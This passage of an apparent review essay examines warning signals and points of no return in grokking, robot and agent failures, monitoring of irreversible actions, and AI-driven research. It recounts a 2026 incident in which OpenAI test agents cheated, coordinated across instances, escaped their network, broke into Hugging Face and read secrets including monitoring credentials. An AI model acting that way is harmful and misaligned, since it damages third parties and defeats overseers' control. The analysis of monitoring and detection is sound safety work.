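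Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from one set of weights and two small batches of examples, A and B, Xu took a step on A and then on B, returned to the starting weights, and took a step on B and then on A. Xu then divided the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the two steps taken from the starting weights.

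Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to 1. A step on A reduces the weight by a tenth of its value, and a step on B subtracts 0.1. Taking A first gives 0.80, and taking B first gives 0.81. The distance between these results is 0.01, and each step has length 0.1 when taken first, so the score is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.1) = 1. If both steps subtracted fixed amounts, their order would make no difference and the score would be 0. Xu raised the alarm when the score was above 20 and at least ten times its starting level.

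In a task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them. In a task about nested brackets, the alarm came first in all 15 runs that grokked. Amplifying the effect made grokking come about 32 per cent sooner in the first task and 50 per cent in the second, and suppressing the related movement of the weights delayed or prevented it. The measure therefore seems to track part of the mechanism behind grokking.

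Knowing that the change is coming is easier than knowing when. For the first task, Xu fitted this formula for the lead time, where t is the number of steps at which the network groks:

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18

At t = 1,700 the formula gives about 970 steps, or 57 per cent of the run. At t = 115,000, roughly the slowest run, it gives about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run. Because the exponent is above 1, the formula must fail for any long enough run. In the slowest runs the alarm came within the first tenth of training, which leaves plenty of time to act but gives little idea of when the event it warns of will happen.

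Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal activity varies in different directions. If p₁ to p_d are the shares of the variation in d directions, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

H is 1 when four directions have equal shares, and about 0.12 when one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each. In all ten runs, H fell below about 0.61 before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps earlier. With only ten runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 69 per cent.

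The threshold was different for another task, at about 0.66, so someone with a new task would have to watch a network grok first to learn its threshold. In a simpler type of network, H collapsed in the same way but no grokking followed, so the rule would have given a false alarm. Truong and colleagues also forecast the time left before grokking, with a 95 per cent range of 6,000 steps either way, about six times the average warning the threshold gave.

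Neither measure relies on critical slowing down, and in one account of grokking there would be little slowing to detect. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network with 170 weights, simple enough to calculate its stable states and the barrier between them. When started at random, the network reached the better state in about 10 passes through the data, but when started in a worse state under identical conditions, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then suddenly escaped. This is hysteresis followed by noise-induced tipping, and the noise comes from the random choice of training examples.

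The average escape time τ follows the rule

log τ = log τ₀ + c × (batch size / learning rate)

where τ₀ and c are constants. Doubling the batch size squares the ratio τ/τ₀, so a wait of 100 times τ₀ becomes one of 10,000 times. Such a barrier is a true separatrix, but whether anyone can get across it depends on the noise and on how long they are prepared to train. Other researchers have looked for a barrier in grokking and found none, so the mechanism itself is in dispute.

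These results are weak evidence about large models. Xu's networks for the two tasks had between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights, and the network for the bracket task had only 50 training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model has more than 400,000 times as many weights as the largest of these. Grokking also has a clear threshold, such as 98 per cent correct on new examples, so researchers can check whether an alarm was right. Misalignment has no agreed scale, and the training step identified as its start depends on the test.

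The sudden turn that Rao and colleagues failed to reproduce was a similar kind of signal in a far larger model, and it did not predict behaviour. A method by Fierro and Roger (2025) is more promising. It compares the changes in a model's weights with a direction already known to produce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it has detected the change towards misalignment during training, though so far only in models with about 7 billion weights.

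### A boundary or a rising cost

Only the network with 170 weights has a demonstrated boundary between two basins, and even that network eventually crosses it unaided. In the larger studies, the effects of training seem instead to become harder to reverse as it continues. To measure this properly, researchers would have to apply one fixed remedy, say 300 harmless examples, at every checkpoint of the same run, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. A true boundary would appear as a step after which the remedy stopped working in any amount. Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to this test, but they recorded when misalignment appeared, not when it became hard to undo.

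Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint never costs more than a new training run. Suppose a developer finishes a run of 600 billion tokens and finds that the data should have changed after the first 20 per cent. Returning to that checkpoint means repeating 480 billion tokens, or 240 billion if the change was needed only from 60 per cent. The cost grows with the delay, and for the largest models it may be more than a developer is willing to pay.

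Rollback works only if someone notices the problem and knows roughly when it began. A model that writes flawed code only when the year is 2024 could pass at every checkpoint if all the tests were set in 2023. Rollback also works only on copies that the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can keep using the faulty version. Publication is therefore the point of no return for rollback, and the developer chooses when it happens.

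## Robots and software agents in the middle of a task

A simulated robot's task is far shorter than a training run, so researchers can replay the task from the same moment many times and measure how likely the robot is still to succeed.

### Finding the boundary by replay

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown used replay to measure the point of no return. They studied OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion weights that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. They ran it on ten simulated household tasks, from 50 starting positions each. Of the 500 runs, 51.6 per cent succeeded, and the rest reached the 520-step limit without finishing. Success rates by task ranged from 12 per cent for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80 per cent for putting a book in a caddy.

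The researchers kept 95 runs for testing, 51 of which had failed. In each failed run, they restored the simulator at a series of saved moments, called probes, and let the robot continue four times from each one. The model always chose its most likely action in the original runs. Doing so again would have reproduced the failure, so for the continuations the software sampled actions according to the model's probabilities. The researchers estimated recoverability as the share of continuations that succeeded, and defined the point of no return as the point where this share falls to 0.1 or less and stays there.

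With four continuations the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so "at or below 0.1" means that all four failed. A robot with a 30 per cent chance of success would still fail all four in 24 per cent of cases. The rule reduces this risk by requiring the later probes to fail as well, but the protection is weak near the end of a run, where few probes remain.

The time limit also affects the result. When 200 steps remained, 18 to 23 per cent of continuations succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent when fewer than 100 remained. A very late point of no return may therefore show only that the robot ran out of time, which an operator could fix by allowing more steps. The main comparison excludes any boundary after step 420.

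Choosing actions at random also changes how the robot behaves. In one original run, the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some of the random continuations shook it free, so the measured boundary came later than the robot's own behaviour would suggest. When the robot was carrying something, random actions instead made it drop the object more often.

The boundary applies only to this robot acting alone. A person able to reach in and straighten a pot could still save some of the runs the study counts as lost, as the scripted manoeuvre did in *RESCUE*.

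### How early the alarms came

Rogers, Lin and Brown also built a failure predictor. It averages the model's internal activity over the last 40 steps and estimates the probability that the run will fail. An alarm goes off when this probability reaches a chosen threshold at two checks in a row. They count an alarm as actionable if it comes before the point of no return, however short the lead time.

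The predictor was scored, like the beehive indicators, by the chance that a failing run gets a higher failure estimate than a successful one, a measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC was 0.81 over all moments of the test runs and 0.71 before the point of no return (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79, based on 25 failures). Some of the 0.71 may come from recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong, because the comparison matched runs by time and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The predictor already scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps, when little can have gone wrong yet.

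The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Its last column applies the measured rates to 100 runs with the study's overall success rate.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an actionable alarm | Median lead time | Alarms in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps | 43 actionable, 33 false |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps | 27 actionable, 13 false |
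| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps | 16 actionable, 7 false |

A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes most of the chances to intervene and leaves less time for the rest. The ratio of actionable to false alarms would be worse for a more reliable robot. If only 5 runs in 100 failed and the rates stayed the same, the lowest threshold would give about 4 actionable alarms and 61 false ones, and the highest would give about 2 actionable alarms and 13 false ones.

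When the researchers lined up 35 failures at their points of no return, the predicted probability of failure rose gradually as recoverability fell. Sudden jumps in the prediction were less useful because 83 per cent of them came after recoverability had dropped to 0.1 or less, so an operator who waited for one would usually be too late.

The probes also limit the precision of the lead-time measurements. The researchers placed them around the predictor's alarms and sudden rises in its estimate, so they could locate each boundary only at those points. If every continuation from the first probe failed, the true boundary lay somewhere before it. The researchers say their results support qualitative conclusions but do not give precise failure times.

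### Errors that agents correct themselves

An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond to it well, and often the best response is to wait. Language-model agents are a clear example. In these programs, a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as clicking on a web page or editing a spreadsheet, and receiving the results.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of such agents. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. Of the 1,403 errors, the agents corrected 725 without help. In one run, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's website. It recognised the mistake one step later and had reopened the airline's page by step 8.

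Most corrections came quickly, with a median of two steps for desktop tasks and three for web tasks, though the slowest took 78 steps. The agents corrected 54.8 per cent of errors in desktop tasks but only 32.8 per cent in web tasks, which used a different model. On desktop tasks in which all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4 per cent of its errors, compared with 43.8 per cent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How long to wait before intervening therefore depends on the model, and a rule that suits one model may not suit its successor.

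Agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18.0 per cent of those in which they corrected some and 20.6 per cent of those in which they corrected none. These are correlations, and errors are probably easier to correct in easy tasks.

After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 per cent of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what worked before. However, the comparison includes only agents that had already corrected one error of that type, so they may simply handle that type well.

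Duan and colleagues then trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would correct it. The program identified between 59 and 75 per cent of the errors that the agents never corrected, depending on the agent's model. The agents corrected about three in ten of the errors that the program marked as needing help. Nobody acted on these predictions, so the study does not show whether help would have worked.

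An error that goes uncorrected in a recording may also have been correctable, since the run could have ended too soon. Replay can show whether it was, for software agents as well as robots. *SecondChance* (2026) restores the situation immediately after an error, including the agent's own record of the task, and lets the agent try again from there. Before the agent acts, the software compares database values and other data with the saved state, so that a faulty restoration isn't mistaken for a failure to recover.

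### When an accurate warning does harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether an agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, their software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run.

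The result depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). That threshold depends only on the ratio of disruption to recovery, d/r. If the two rates are equal, the intervention helps only agents that fail more than half the time.

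In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12 per cent and d was about 56 per cent, almost five times as high. The table shows how these rates would affect agents of different reliability.

| Failures without help, in 100 runs | Runs rescued | Runs ruined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 (as in the pilot) | 10.7 | 6.2 | +4.5 |
| 82 | 9.8 | 10.1 | about 0 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 33.6 | −28.8 |

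The intervention helped in the pilot, where the agent failed so often that there were few successes to disrupt. Across all 202 household tasks, the best form of intervention raised the success rates of three agents by 2.8, 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points. All three gains were below about four points, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the agents succeeded more often and the interventions did not help. With intervention, the success rate of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0 per cent to 38.5 per cent at best. Another agent's rate fell by at least 2.3 percentage points, and the third's stayed the same at best. On GAIA, a mixed set of tasks for AI assistants, every form of intervention lowered every agent's success rate.

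On HotPotQA, one agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time without help and 51 per cent with the critic. It succeeded 49 per cent of the time when interventions were equally frequent but came at random moments, so most of the harm came from the interruption itself, not the critic's mistakes. Nearly all the ruined runs had an intervention at the first or second step. The agent already had the right answer, treated the interruption as a sign of error, and switched to a worse approach. Allowing interventions only after step 5 raised the success rate to 53 per cent.

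Acting earlier therefore made things worse here. Stopping an agent too soon can turn a success into a failure, whereas stopping the fertiliser at Peter Lake a week too soon would have done the lake no harm. The designer of a system like this has to find a window between intervening too early and too late.

Better prediction would not remove the limit. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that the three agents would gain 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA if a perfect critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points, without disturbing either run. That approach needs a reliable way to tell which result is better, and it suits only tasks that an agent can safely do twice, which excludes tasks like paying an invoice.

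The interventions were deliberately simple, and Vasudev and colleagues expect that more specific ones might disrupt less. They recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before turning on any intervention. The measurements would have to come from the same kind of task because the rates vary so much between agents and subjects.

### Help that fits the error

More specific help can work much better. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for particular problems, such as an agent repeating itself or making claims that its observations don't support. When it finds one, it gives the agent a few short lessons from cases where agents recovered from similar problems. For example, it might advise an agent that keeps getting empty search results to broaden its search.

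To test the effect, Ji and colleagues took 200 moments at which the monitor had detected a problem and continued each run twice from the same state, once with the advice and once without. The agents got past the immediate problem in 60.5 per cent of cases with advice and 33.5 per cent without. Final scores were tied in 101 pairs. In the other 99, the advised run scored better in 74 and worse in 25, a split that chance alone would very rarely produce.

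The monitor itself assessed whether an agent had got past a problem, and people who reviewed 99 of those assessments agreed with 81.8 per cent of them. The final scores came from the benchmarks, so they don't depend on the monitor's assessments.

In a simulated online shop, the agent's average score was 0.170 without help and 0.468 with the full system, which checks whether help is needed before intervening. When the system intervened without that check, the score was 0.136, lower than with no help. This agrees with what Vasudev and colleagues found.

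Like the Peter Lake experiment, this one compares help given at the alarm with no help, so it doesn't show when help would come too late.

### Acts that take effect in one step

A robot that fumbles a pot, or an agent on the wrong web page, usually has some steps left to recover. But making a payment, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file can, in a single step, take the system from a safe state to one it can't recover from, and every reading before that step may be normal.

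*AgentRewind* (2026) gives an agent a "rewind" action that returns both its environment and its own record of the task to an earlier checkpoint. This works only on things that the operator controls and the software can restore, such as a folder of files. It cannot recover money that has reached someone else's bank account. Rewinding can also add to the damage, because an agent whose record no longer contains the payment might make it again.

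*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. The table adds an example of each.

| Class of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | reading a file | nothing |
| has an exact inverse | renaming a file | renaming it back |
| allows compensation | booking a flight | cancelling and paying a fee |
| irreversible | emailing a secret to a stranger | no action is enough |

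The paper argues that a better language model cannot make these actions easier to undo, and that only a change in the tools or the workflow can, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last. This is true if the sequence of actions is fixed, but a better model might choose a different sequence, and could itself leave the payment until the user had confirmed the details.

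Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a stronger claim about monitoring. They assume that an irreversible act takes no time at all, and that the rate at which such acts occur depends only on what the agent is permitted to do. If that rate is Λ per hour, the probability of at least one such act in T hours is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At one act per 1,000 hours, the probability is about 9.5 per cent over 100 hours. The formula has no term for the monitors, so adding more of them, or making them faster or more accurate, does not change this. A monitor needs something to detect and then time to react, and under these assumptions the first thing to detect is the completed act. The operator can lower the probability only by taking the permission away.

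Nagaraj and Lee use this to explain some common precautions. Trading firms' systems enforce a maximum order size before an order goes out. Companies may give a coding agent read-only access to their files, and an assistant that talks to customers may be unable to issue payments.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they may not hold, partly because trouble often starts before the irreversible act. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and takes over an agent, which then makes irreversible payments at a rate of 0.1 per hour. If nobody stops the agent for ten hours, the probability that it makes at least one payment is 63 per cent. If a monitor notices the takeover and stops the agent after one hour, the probability is 9.5 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee allow the rate to rise when an agent goes wrong, but they assume that no monitor can end that condition or change the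 rate. This assumption is too pessimistic for a takeover that shows in the agent's behaviour, though it is realistic for an agent whose first wrong step is the payment itself.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that their assumptions also fail if there is any interval between the agent's decision and its effect. If a payment system holds each transfer for a while, or asks for confirmation, a monitor can stop the transfer in time. By their figures for a trading agent, a monitor that checks ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to gather enough evidence that something is wrong, and 0.05 seconds to react. A ten-second hold would usually be enough. With the same quality of evidence but a check every 30 seconds, detection takes about 17 minutes, and the hold would have to be longer than that.

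They classify such delays as prevention, not monitoring, because somebody has to build them in beforehand, so much of the disagreement is about terminology. A hold only postpones the payment unless a monitor checks it in the meantime, and without the hold the monitor would detect the payment too late. The simulation in their paper cannot settle the matter, because it assumes that irreversible acts happen at random times that monitors cannot influence, and it shows what follows from that assumption without testing it.

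An operator can check whether a monitor reads each payment request before the bank receives it or only reads the record after payments have gone out. Improving the monitor can stop the first bad payment only if it reads the requests beforehand. False alarms also do less harm at that point than in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, since a delayed payment can still go ahead once somebody has checked it.

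### Learning which actions are reversible

A system can hold back irreversible actions only if it can identify them before taking them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes classifying agents' actions by reversibility, cites two early approaches.

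In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained one robot controller to do a task and a second to return to the starting position. The second controller also learned to estimate how likely it was to get back. If an action would make that estimate too low, the system stopped the first controller and returned to the start. This estimate is a learned measure of recoverability, and the return controller is the stated policy. Relative reachability, a method from Krakovna and colleagues, instead penalises a program for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

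Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) found a way to learn reversibility from recordings alone. They trained a neural network to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. A broken vase always comes after a whole one, so the network learns to order that pair correctly. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the network gives each order a probability near 50%. If the network gives one order a high probability, the change between the two moments is probably irreversible. They used this to steer programs away from irreversible moves, including in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out.

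The method needs no list of dangerous actions, but it can wrongly classify habitual actions as irreversible. If an agent always opens a file and then renames it, the order is predictable even though both steps are easy to undo. Missing an irreversible act is a more serious mistake. The method can't learn about acts that never appear in the recordings, and developers have good reason to keep irreversible ones rare. An agent can perform them safely in a simulation, but the simulation must include the same irreversible acts as the real system.

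Newer work on language-model agents relies more on descriptions of the tools. *POLAR* (2026) uses a structured description of how actions relate to one another to score how reversible each proposed action is. It also works out the steps that would undo the action and shows them before anyone approves it, whereas earlier systems ran such steps only after a failure. A person asked to approve a deletion can therefore see whether there is a backup to restore. The accuracy of this information depends on the description, which may list a backup that no longer works.

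## Unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026: how long before anyone knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Researchers cannot repeat this incident with an earlier response, as they could with the tasks in the studies of robots and software agents. But both companies have published dated records of when the alarms came, which researchers can use to work out what people could still have prevented at each point.

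### From the first breach to the last shutdown

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, on a network meant to keep the agents off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many agents given one of those 198 looked for ways to cheat.

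Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of these joined the intrusion.

Most times in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

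| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | 11 July, 04:38 | – |
| Agents first run their own commands there | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours |
| Agents download private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 1 day 20 hours |
| Last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 5 days |
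| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July, hour not given | about 9 days |
| OpenAI shuts down a last version of the model family | 29 July | 18 days |

Hugging Face has not published the exact time it detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week", after activity over a weekend. This suggests Monday 13 July, between 43 and 58 hours after the first breach. By then, the agents had gone from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. That escalation took less than 13 hours.

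Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, but nobody connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, but the intrusion was already slowing. It later recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July and 3,892 from 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The response was therefore only part of the reason the intrusion ended.

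### Nine days to find the cause

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in but did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert on 19 July concerned a different intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. The two companies needed each other's evidence to establish the cause.

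OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the Hugging Face intrusion had ended six days earlier and had already been public for three days.

The delay made further damage possible. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service. If OpenAI had found the cause by 17 July and removed the keys, the agents probably could not have regained control this way.

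The alert on 19 July did come before some of the damage. It was raised at 12:03, and at 14:43 agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the test only at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to this alert, responders would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

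Containment took even longer. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the model family. It then found another version running and shut that down on 29 July.

### What nobody could undo

Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to five datasets containing solutions to security tests. Some private data also passed through public pages on Hugging Face, where other people could have copied it.

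The point of no return for information is the moment it is copied. After that, the owners of a test can write new questions but cannot make the old answers secret again. The agents downloaded the source code on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### Warnings before 11 July

OpenAI's report describes several earlier signs.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time | Response | Days before the breach |
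|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | agents reached the internet without permission | an internal team, at about that time | the significance did not reach the leaders of incident response | 46 |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | on-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym | they advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | an internal service had failed after heavy use by agents | incident responders | they took it offline and closed the known routes | 6 |
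| 8 July | agents reached the internet again | nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | none | 3 |

The alert of 27 June was actionable in the sense used for the robot experiments, because it came two weeks before the breach and staff could have stopped the test within hours. Unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003, whose alarm system had failed without their knowledge, OpenAI's staff had a working alarm. They identified the agents as the source of the alert but misjudged how serious it was.

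The response on 5 July was early but too weak. OpenAI paused evaluations after the second alert, although Casar, a US congressman, wrote to the company that it had allowed them to continue after both alerts. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest new runs in the data of Wijk and colleagues began at about 21:00 that day, and agents were on the internet again about three hours later, by 00:06 on 8 July.

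Training was part of the cause. In May and June, OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the intrusion while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. In some cases, training rewarded them for getting around restrictions. Rebuilding the service on 5 and 6 July erased the messages but could not change what the model had learned. Stopping the training runs in late May, when the internal team saw the first signs, might have kept the model from learning some of this.

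According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors it now uses, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have left enough time to stop the test. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and detecting a known intrusion afterwards is easier than recognising a new one among thousands of harmless runs. Its statement also does not include the monitors' false-alarm rate in a normal week.

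Some of the evidence was also public. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) dates the episode to earlier in 2026. If the posts came before July, anyone who checked the wiki's edit history could have seen that something was wrong.

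The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts and decisions come from the company's own account. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company detected and investigated the incident. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the intrusion. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing.

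### Delays in other cases

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, after the July intrusion, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The table compares four further cases, whose chronologies are much less complete.

| Case | When the agents acted | When the company knew | Disclosure | Delay from first act to disclosure |
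|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and the portal of Medicare, the US public health insurer | 18 June | August, day not established | to the US government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic models in wrongly configured tests | from April | not established | to the public, 30 July | at least 3 months |
| a Google test | May | not established | confirmed about 19 September | at least 16 weeks, slightly less if late May |
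| an OpenAI training run | 20 September | not established | by 25 September | at most 5 days |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates for OpenAI's training run come from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Medicare and Google dates are provisional because they still need checking against the organisations' own statements. If Google's test took place on 31 May, the delay was 111 days.

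A late disclosure does not prove late detection, since a company may know about an intrusion for weeks before announcing it. Only the Medicare case has even approximate dates for both detection and disclosure. OpenAI learned of that intrusion between six and eleven weeks after it happened, and took at least ten more days to tell the government.

### A warning, or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". On this view, the incident matters because agents took dangerous actions that nobody had directed, and more capable agents could do more harm in the same way. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was outside their task and joined it anyway, while others refused.

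Many security specialists draw more familiar lessons. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and recommends established precautions such as isolating systems that run untrusted code. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warning signs. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this view. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

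The two views differ most on whether ordinary repairs would be enough. The repairs of 5 and 6 July were ordinary, and the agents got around them within hours of the tests resuming. A determined human intruder might have done the same, but companies do not usually train the people who break into their systems. Speed matters on both views, because a team that checks its alerts on Monday cannot stop an intrusion that spreads in 13 hours on a Saturday.

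OpenAI's response came about a week too late to prevent the theft of Hugging Face's code. It may still have come early enough to prevent a larger intrusion, since OpenAI shut down the model responsible for most of the activity and later paused some of its training. Nobody can check this, because no larger intrusion has happened. A larger one might also not set off an alarm in time. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day.

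## AI systems that build their successors

People designed the training that shaped the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. AI agents now do much of that kind of work, so a fault in one generation of models could carry over to the next. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its software. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

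People still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model, but they check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic staff review about 50 transcripts a week, or at most about one in a million transcripts by Pistillo and colleagues' calculation.

AI systems that build their successors create two feedback loops that may have thresholds. Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI, and AI that resists oversight can help produce successors that resist it too.

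### When research speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company whose supply of computer chips is fixed. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many, doubling its research capacity. But the next improvement will probably be harder to find.

Whether AI research accelerates by itself depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if twice as many researchers make the software twice as efficient, and 2 if they make it four times as efficient. Research accelerates only if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then yields more than one doubling of research capacity.

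For example, suppose the first doubling of capacity takes 12 months, and twice as many researchers can always do the same work in half the time. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, but the workforce is now twice as large. If r = 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work and 8.5 months. If r = 0.5, it takes four times as much work and 24 months.

| Doubling of research capacity | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
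|---|---|---|---|
| first | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| all five | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill say that work on this question has so far relied on flawed data and models. The estimates also apply to a future in which AI does all the research, so they don't measure how strong the loop is today.

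### How close research is to the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out a condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

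- the returns to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index
- the number of points gained each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, which is about 6.5

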